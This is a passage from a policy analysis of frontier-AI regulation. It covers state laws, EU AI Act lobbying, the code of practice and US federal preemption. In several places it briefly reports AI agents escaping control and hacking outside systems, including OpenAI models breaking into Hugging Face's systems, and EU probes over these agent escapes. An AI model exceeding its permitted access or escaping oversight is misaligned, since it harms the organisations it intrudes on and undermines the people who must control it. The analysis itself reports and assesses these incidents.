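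New York had a defensible reason to imitate California. A developer that must write two slightly different reports about the same model spends more without making the model safer, and Hochul presented the law as a shared standard for the two states. New York could not change California's law, so matching it meant accepting its lower fines. The Trump administration had also ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws a few days before she signed, which may have made wording already enacted in California seem less risky.

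None of this required New York to give up the ban on dangerous models. Hochul chose to keep a stricter deadline, so she could presumably have insisted on more. Companies benefited from their success in California first when SB 53 lost its stricter terms, and again when New York adopted the weakened version.

### Illinois brings the audits back

Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It resembles California's and New York's laws but also requires annual audits by an independent third party, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no comparable requirement in either of those laws, though the Springfield Business Journal reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered.

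| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

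The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later California bill, describes how the Illinois audits will work:

1. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hires an outside auditor each year and gives it all the material it reasonably needs.
2. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, and explains any important deviation.
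3. It assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce them.
4. It discloses its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.
5. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the report. The developer publishes a high-level summary.

These audits check whether a company complies with the law, which mostly means following a framework the company wrote itself. A company with a weak framework could pass every year. Still, the auditor would notice if a company had promised a test and never run it, and officials would then find out.

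OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill in the legislature, and only five senators voted against it, the Daily Herald reported. It passed the House unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker said states had to act because the federal government was unwilling to, according to StateScoop.

TechNet opposed the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is a problem because the law tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and hardly any exist yet for AI models. Illinois has given the industry about eighteen months to develop some.

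The leading developers' views on audits had changed since 2024. In March of that year, Anthropic wrote that it expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but that nobody yet knew what the tests should look like. By June 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and government power to block models that failed. OpenAI asked for a federal audit law the same month. These proposals came too late to prompt the Illinois bill, which legislators had passed in late May, but the two companies' support probably made its audits much easier to defend against TechNet.

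Self-interest could explain why both companies took this position. Anthropic had already promised regular outside reviews, and large developers can afford auditors. They can also budget for audits in advance, which they can't do for a lawsuit over a catastrophe. OpenAI had also backed a separate Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to a secondhand account on the website anintent.

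Illinois's audit requirement may matter outside the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models across the country. If so, a company that never promised an audit will have to pay for one because Illinois requires it.

### California's laws on auditors

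At least four California bills introduced in 2025, including SB 53, lost an audit clause during the legislative process. The bills covered subjects ranging from companion chatbots to health care. The Assembly committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct an audit and what standards apply. It based this on a letter in which CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and another group called the existing supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Opponents of audits have an interest in giving that explanation rather than saying they dislike audits, but it did give legislators a problem they could fix.

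On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills that try to fix it. AB 1405 requires California to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The companies these organizations assess may pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result.

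SB 813 explicitly lets developers choose whether to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. California has therefore regulated auditors without yet requiring anyone to undergo an audit. Illinois has made audits mandatory, although there are no agreed standards for auditors yet.

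Both California laws became weaker before Newsom signed them. SB 813 would originally have created a seven-member commission to write minimum safety standards and a more demanding set. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on August 24. Early versions of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The summary of the final version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore join a company soon after auditing it, unless the law's general rules on conflicts of interest prevent this.

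MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills, although the two companies would have preferred federal standards. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that without federal action, California could "help establish the rules of the road".

BSA, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a business group, welcomed the previous day's cuts to SB 813 in a letter of August 25 but still opposed the bill. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need an audit before it regulates auditors. It also noted that courts may consider whether a company had an audit when someone sues over harm from AI, so companies might feel forced to buy audits that the law calls voluntary. That is probably true, and many supporters of audits would be glad of the pressure.

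BSA's letter lists OpenAI as a member, so OpenAI was publicly backing a bill that its own trade group was trying to stop. This could reflect honest disagreement among members or a convenient division of labor.

The industry's objections also seem circular. In Illinois, TechNet opposed compulsory audits because there were no standards for auditors. In California, TechNet opposed a bill to create such standards because they would add to a patchwork of state rules, and BSA objected that nobody had yet decided who needed auditing. The two groups can answer that they want national or international standards first. That position is consistent, but under it no state could require an audit until another body had finished those standards, and neither group set a date for that.

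### Connecticut ignores a request for a veto

Companies don't always get what they ask for. In 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5, a broad AI bill that includes a pilot program for independent verification of AI systems. The tech trade group CCIA opposed the bill at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont in May to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

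This shows that a trade group's opposition is not enough to stop a state law, but it is weaker evidence of how much companies change the laws that pass. The legislature had finished the text by the time CCIA asked for a veto, so any concessions would have come earlier. SB 53 also became law over trade groups' objections, but its audit requirement had already been removed. Counting only vetoes and signatures would treat both bills as defeats for the industry and miss changes like that one.

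### Four clauses from origin to statute

The states took some of their clauses from promises and others from elsewhere:

| Clause | First important version | Voluntary first? | Weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 threshold | Biden's executive order, 2023 | No | Smaller companies escape most duties | Later training counts toward the total |
| Published safety frameworks | Company policies of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 | Yes | No duty to hold back unsafe models | Fines for breaking the framework |
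| Incident reporting | White House promise to share information, 2023 | Partly | California excludes many incidents without injuries | Deadlines, and reports to the government |
| Outside audits | A few companies' frameworks and SB 1047, 2024 | For a few companies | Absent from SB 53; audits elsewhere check compliance more than safety | Annual audits in Illinois |

The compute threshold came from an order that companies had to obey. The White House commitments had compared new models with named products such as GPT-4, a method unsuited to a statute. SB 1047 borrowed the order's threshold for models and its definition of a large computing cluster, including the figure of 10^20 operations per second. SB 53 kept the threshold but dropped the duties on clusters. It also counts the computing that a developer uses for reinforcement learning and other later training, which partly addresses Ball's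 complaint that thresholds missed the first reasoning models. The threshold is still in use almost two years after the order ended.

Safety frameworks are the strongest case for the first-step view. In SB 53, legislators found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice but that not all of them were reporting enough, so they made the frameworks compulsory. The law covers most of the topics in the Seoul text, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, and adds the risks of models that a company uses only internally. It also prohibits materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework.

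Companies had promised in Seoul to stop if they could not make a model safe enough, but SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company could comply with that part of the law by publishing a framework that allowed it to release almost anything, then following it. Legislators had tried to make something like the Seoul promise binding. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would both have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban became law.

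The states' incident reporting rules are based less on the companies' voluntary promises. In 2023, companies agreed to share information about dangers and attempts to defeat safeguards, mostly through their own forum. They did not promise to report specific accidents to a government by a deadline, so the states added that requirement, which is the most useful part of incident reporting.

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or some larger catastrophe. It must report a loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without any reported injuries, so the company may have had no duty to report it under the loss-of-control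 clause. A law meant to give officials early warning should cover such an escape. Illinois requires companies to report critical incidents to its emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to particlenews, but a shorter deadline doesn't help when an incident falls outside the law's definition.

With audits, unlike frameworks, the law came before most of the companies' promises. The White House commitments included outside red-teaming but no audits, and by 2025 only a few companies had promised outside reviews of whether they followed their own rules. California legislators proposed compulsory audits in 2024 and 2025, but neither proposal became law. Illinois adopted an audit requirement in July 2026, and six companies promised outside audits in the White House accord that September.

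The Illinois version makes one important improvement on the accord by letting the attorney general read the audit reports, but it is weaker than Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. Under that plan, which no state yet requires, evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and would publish their own review, including any disagreement with the company about how dangerous a model is.

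## Company influence on the EU AI Act and its code of practice

American companies made promises first, and states later wrote some of them into law. The European Union legislated first. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, set binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and independent experts then wrote a voluntary code explaining how to fulfill them. Companies tried to influence both texts, and later when the Act's duties would begin.

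The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, mostly regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, imposed strict requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. Models like GPT-3 didn't fit this scheme because customers could use them for almost anything. Lawmakers could treat every such model as high-risk, or they could leave the duties to whichever company used it for a high-risk purpose.

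### OpenAI's paper and the high-risk label

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. The company asked them to:

- keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2 out of the high-risk category unless someone used them for a high-risk purpose;
- drop an amendment that would have put systems in that category if their text or images could pass for human work;
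- exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions;
- let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first.

The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It no longer classed general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and it left out the amendment. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The position also gave powerful "foundation models" their own, shorter list of duties, which OpenAI supported.

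OpenAI may not have caused these changes. Microsoft and Google had also argued for them, and some conservative members of Parliament thought the label would cover many harmless activities. Their concern was reasonable, since a program that drafts a job advertisement is much less dangerous than one that rejects applicants.

The paper is better evidence of how a company can use its voluntary measures. OpenAI described its safeguards at length and seemed to suggest that they were a reason not to classify its systems as high-risk. Leufer complained that the company boasted about its safety work but refused when lawmakers proposed making that work a legal minimum. Critics of voluntary commitments predict very similar behavior. But the high-risk rules went well beyond OpenAI's existing safeguards, so the company could oppose them without opposing a law that required what it already did.

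### Lobbying on foundation models

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained several companies' position papers through freedom of information requests. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) shows that once Parliament had settled its position, companies turned to the national governments that still had to agree to the Act. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that were not yet on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta objected to copyright rules for foundation models. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that put its own wording beside the versions of the Commission, Parliament and Council.

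In October 2023, negotiators considered a top tier of rules for the most capable models, with regular checks by outside auditors. Microsoft responded that the Act should cover only those models. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier. Microsoft had sounded stricter in Washington that year, when it proposed licensing.

Two European start-ups had more influence on their own governments. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). It argued that the law should regulate applications, not models. Mistral AI was founded in France in spring 2023. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. He had called for more regulation while in office, but now warned that the Act's rules would in effect prevent European language models from emerging.

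On November 18, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing that a code of conduct govern foundation models instead of rules in the Act. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that developers would have published technical data sheets on their models, and authorities could have punished them only after repeated breaches. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council, had proposed that the most powerful models undergo red-teaming before release and outside audits afterward, according to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023).

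The start-ups' lobbying probably mattered. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron, the founder of Dust, another French start-up, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next. But France and Germany also had a reason to listen, because they wanted domestic AI companies that could compete with American ones.

### What the companies got

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model some duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

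| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No high-risk label by default | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Granted |
| No mention of independent experts | Microsoft | Mostly granted in the Act, but the later code includes outside evaluators |
| Exemption for models not yet on the market | Microsoft | Partly granted, through an exemption for research and development |
| No special tier for the most advanced models | Google | Refused |
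| No copyright disclosures | Google, Microsoft | Refused |
| Rules for applications, none for models | Aleph Alpha | Refused |
| A code of conduct, with penalties only after repeated breaches | France, Germany, Italy | Code adopted, but with binding duties and fines behind it |

The start-ups failed to stop the Act from regulating models, but its final terms suited them. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, so the strictest duties did not yet apply to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that developers of open models were exempted from some of the paperwork, an exemption Macron had openly lobbied for. Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's said it was "fine".

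The companies narrowed the AI Act but did not stop it. Parliament's version would have required developers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and democracy, but the final Act left out most of those duties. It kept a legal duty to reduce the most serious risks and a regulator that can fine developers. As of late 2026, the United States had neither at the federal level.

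### How experts wrote the code

Lawmakers added general-purpose models to the Act late and left their duties vague. Formal technical standards would have taken too long, so the Act provided for a code of practice instead. It came about as follows:

1. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, organized the drafting.
2. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text over about nine months. More than a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society had a chance to comment, though the Act gave model developers the leading role among them.
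3. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.
4. The Commission and a board of national representatives confirmed that developers could use it to demonstrate compliance.
5. The duties themselves began to apply on August 2, 2025.

Companies again had better access than their critics. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl found that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also mentions concerns that several American developers had privileged access near the end. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, recommended the finished code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

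Access doesn't show how much a company changed, though. On several points the finished safety chapter is stricter than California's SB 53.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. It requires each signatory to have a safety framework, much like those that developers had published since 2023, and sets out what the company must do with it:

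1. Identify the systemic risks of a model. Every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.
2. Test the model in conditions that reveal its real abilities, including as an agent with tools. Independent evaluators play a part.
3. Work out how harm could happen, estimate how bad it would be, and keep watching for problems after release.
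4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers linked to the model's capabilities and a safety margin for uncertainty.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, restrict the model or don't release it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The last step is close to the Seoul promise to hold back unsafe models, which California and New York left out of their laws. The EU code ties this step to a law with penalties. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary promise can help shape binding rules without losing much of its strength.

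The code's list of four compulsory risks also limits how far a company can narrow its own framework. OpenAI stopped specific tests of persuasion in April 2025, three months before the code included harmful manipulation as one of the four.

The code still leaves companies a lot of discretion. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it often calls for measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art" and lets each developer choose and justify them. It lists many possible safeguards without making them compulsory. A company that sets its risk tiers too high could release a dangerous model and argue that it followed the code. The AI Office could disagree, whereas no official was responsible for challenging such claims under the Seoul commitments.

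### What a company gains by signing

A developer must obey the Act whether or not it signs the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other developers must show that they comply in some other way, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. These advantages give even a reluctant company a reason to sign, as with the EU's disinformation code.

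Signing the code does not guarantee protection from prosecution. Gardhouse and colleagues say that signing creates a "presumption of conformity", but the Commission says only that companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance. A company may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office must review the code at least every two years.

The Commission also promised that, at first, officials would assume good faith and work with a signatory that did not carry out every measure immediately. France, Germany and Italy had asked for something similar in 2023, a code without initial sanctions. But a developer that ignores the Act can now be fined even if it has not repeatedly broken a code.

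### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the code on August 1. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Major Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about scope is plausible, because the code is much more detailed than the law. But it is a better argument for proving compliance another way, which Meta is allowed to do, than for having no code. Legal uncertainty is a stranger reason to refuse, because Meta now has to persuade the AI Office that it complies without an agreed text to cite.

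xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business. Its later lawsuit against California's training-data law supports the second part of that explanation. Its commitment to the safety chapter is harder to assess, because weeks after announcing that it would sign, it dropped outside testing of its safeguards from its own framework.

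The leading developers that signed the code are still signatories. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has since shrunk to 21 full signatories plus xAI, but the companies that left are small. Meta is still not on the list.

### The campaign for a pause

In July 2025, while the experts were finishing the code, founders and executives from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of 60 companies, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. BeBeez, a business news site, named the founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs among the signatories, along with Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. Dozens of start-ups had made a similar request days earlier.

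The letter asked for a pause in the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission did not pause the duties for models, and Mistral and Black Forest Labs still signed the code. A company that wants a law delayed can also choose the easiest way to comply if the delay is refused, so their signatures are poor evidence that they supported the law.

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several EU digital laws. The part on AI would have delayed the high-risk duties until standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It came into force on July 27, six days before many of the original duties were due to start. The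 terms, mostly from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, are:

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most duties to tell people about AI use | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
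| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Omnibus also weakened some duties. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Most AI safety components in machinery will fall under separate rules, a change that AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes to lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Other changes made the law stricter. Legislators banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and they extended the AI Office's supervision to more AI systems.

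### Why some duties slipped

The legislators' own explanation, given in the preamble, was that technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise companies were late, which made compliance harder than expected (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). A maker of hiring software, for example, has to show that its product is accurate and robust, and without standards it can hardly know what evidence would be enough. In 2026, the standards for high-risk systems were still not expected until the last quarter of the year.

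Companies may share some responsibility for the lack of standards, because industry supplies most members of the committee that writes them. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large technology companies were leading the process and that consultants didn't have to disclose their clients. If this is true, companies had a chance to weaken the standards, but it doesn't show that they delayed them. Now that the dates are fixed, a late standard no longer automatically postpones the law.

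The US government also put pressure on the EU. In 2023 it suggested that experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent. In 2025 its mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). After companies signed the code, the Trump administration accused the European Commission of forcing American firms to join.

The rules for general-purpose models, which the US government and American developers disliked most, took effect on time, while makers of high-risk systems got 12 to 16 more months. This suggests that the delay owed more to missing standards and to European industry than to American pressure. Developers of general-purpose models had a finished code of practice, so they couldn't claim not to know how to comply. Makers of high-risk systems had nothing comparable. The voluntary code probably helped binding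 rules stay on schedule, which is the opposite of what critics of voluntary measures would expect. The comparison is imperfect because the high-risk rules affect far more companies, including many of Europe's largest employers, and those companies had more political support for a delay.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, examine their models, order recalls and impose fines. That summer's hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the first test of these powers. Both companies told the Commission before the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

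In October, after consulting a panel of scientific experts, the AI Office sent both companies formal questions about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organizations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Their latest replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was studying the answers.

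Both companies signed the code, which requires them to assess risks including hacking and loss of control. The Commission can therefore judge them against a detailed text rather than only the Act's general wording. Signing may have reduced scrutiny of the two companies in ordinary times, but it also makes a serious failure easier to describe.

The companies may have a defense, because the Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official agreed the rules don't cover the testing itself, but said the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission can also point out that developers of models with systemic risk must deal with risks from development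 as well as use.

The outcome matters, though Microsoft's request to exempt models that are not on the market looked minor in 2023. If a court read the research exemption broadly, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments outside the Act's reach until it released the model. If the Commission's reading prevailed, the Act would cover a model's escape, but officials might still have no power to intervene beforehand.

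## How the fight over state laws affects the timing of a federal law

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, though companies and trade groups had spent much of the previous 18 months asking it for a single national rule. The early proposals would only have stopped states from regulating AI, while later ones offered federal duties in exchange. That difference largely explains why the early proposals failed and why a serious bill now exists.

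### A ban with nothing in its place

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a clause in Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" (quoted in Hung, 2026), as well as laws on AI systems and automated decision systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported it. The clause contained no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked, although Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts with a substantive federal rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

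Senators tried to save the moratorium by making it a condition of federal broadband grants. But the wording seemed to put a whole $42.5 billion program at risk, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), and the backlash continued. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored a five-year compromise and then turned against it, saying Congress couldn't block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

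Blackburn's objection left room for preemption as part of a larger deal, but supporters of preemption kept asking for it first. In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans then dropped a block on state AI laws from the annual defense bill, according to a reposted news article, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

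### Pressure without a statute

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But a president can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of EPIC pointed out within days, so the order could work only through lawsuits, funding conditions and persuasion.

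White House persuasion may have helped stop a state bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

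On March 20 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The laws the White House most wanted to displace included those requiring frontier developers to report on safety, according to the legal website Just Security. CCIA's Matt Schruers praised the framework's urgency and warned that rules "not calibrated for risk" might face legal challenges, Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

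### Colorado rewrites its law before a ruling

Colorado's experience shows that a lawsuit can affect a law before a judge rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which addressed discrimination by high-risk AI systems. On May 14, 2026, while the suits were pending, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

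A working group was already renegotiating the act in February, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. Still, a pending suit gives legislators a reason to settle, because defending a law is expensive and losing could encourage challenges elsewhere. The plaintiffs got a weaker law sooner than they were likely to get one from a court or Congress.

They did not get a precedent, though, because there was no ruling on the merits. Companies still can't tell how many other state laws would survive a challenge, and they may have to sue again in the next state. That uncertainty could make a federal law more attractive to them. But if lawsuits reliably soften state laws, companies have less need to accept federal duties in return for preemption. Colorado is only one case, so it can't show which effect is larger.

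### The June draft

By May 2026, major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included incident reporting, outside audits and $100 million a year for CAISI.

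According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), BSA and another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Less than three months later, BSA opposed California's SB 813, which only set up a system of voluntary audits. The group was evidently willing to accept compulsory federal audits combined with preemption, but not a milder state law without it. This fits its stated preference for national standards and suggests that its members value preemption highly.

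Industry was divided, however. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, labor and civil society opposed the bill. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the preemption clause in court.

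Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gave a detailed reason to take that warning seriously. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he expected judges to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its label. The Supreme Court had earlier struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be struck down if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have displaced even Colorado's softened law.

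Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it blocked so many future state laws. Fiefia objected to the length of the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel that Keith covered.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft for seven weeks, then introduced its main safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. Larger developers have more duties, and each tier in this table also has the duties of the tiers above it. The terms come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

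| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance; register with the Commerce Department |
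| Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Hire a federally licensed organization to assess, at least every six months, whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which California's revenue threshold can miss. The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would cover escapes like the Hugging Face breach more clearly than California's law does.

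The adequacy assessments go further than Illinois's compliance audits, but their standard is loose. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could therefore approve a very risky model by predicting large benefits, and both the benefits and the risk would be rough guesses.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. Companies would also benefit, because these orders would become the only way federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds. On June 12 the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. In practice, Bullock writes, this forced the company to withdraw the model from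 the public. The bill would give a company in that position the right to a hearing and, once the order was final, the right to challenge it in court.

*What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, quoted nine organizations, mostly research and advocacy groups. None was a frontier developer or a trade group, and some had criticized the June draft. The organizations' main remaining complaints were about what would happen to state law.

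### What Section 9(b) would block

Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws. The ban is much narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

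The bill doesn't define "new," so California could argue that duties already in force are not new. But the bill also stops states from *enforcing* such requirements, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A court might have to decide whether the bill blocks those laws.

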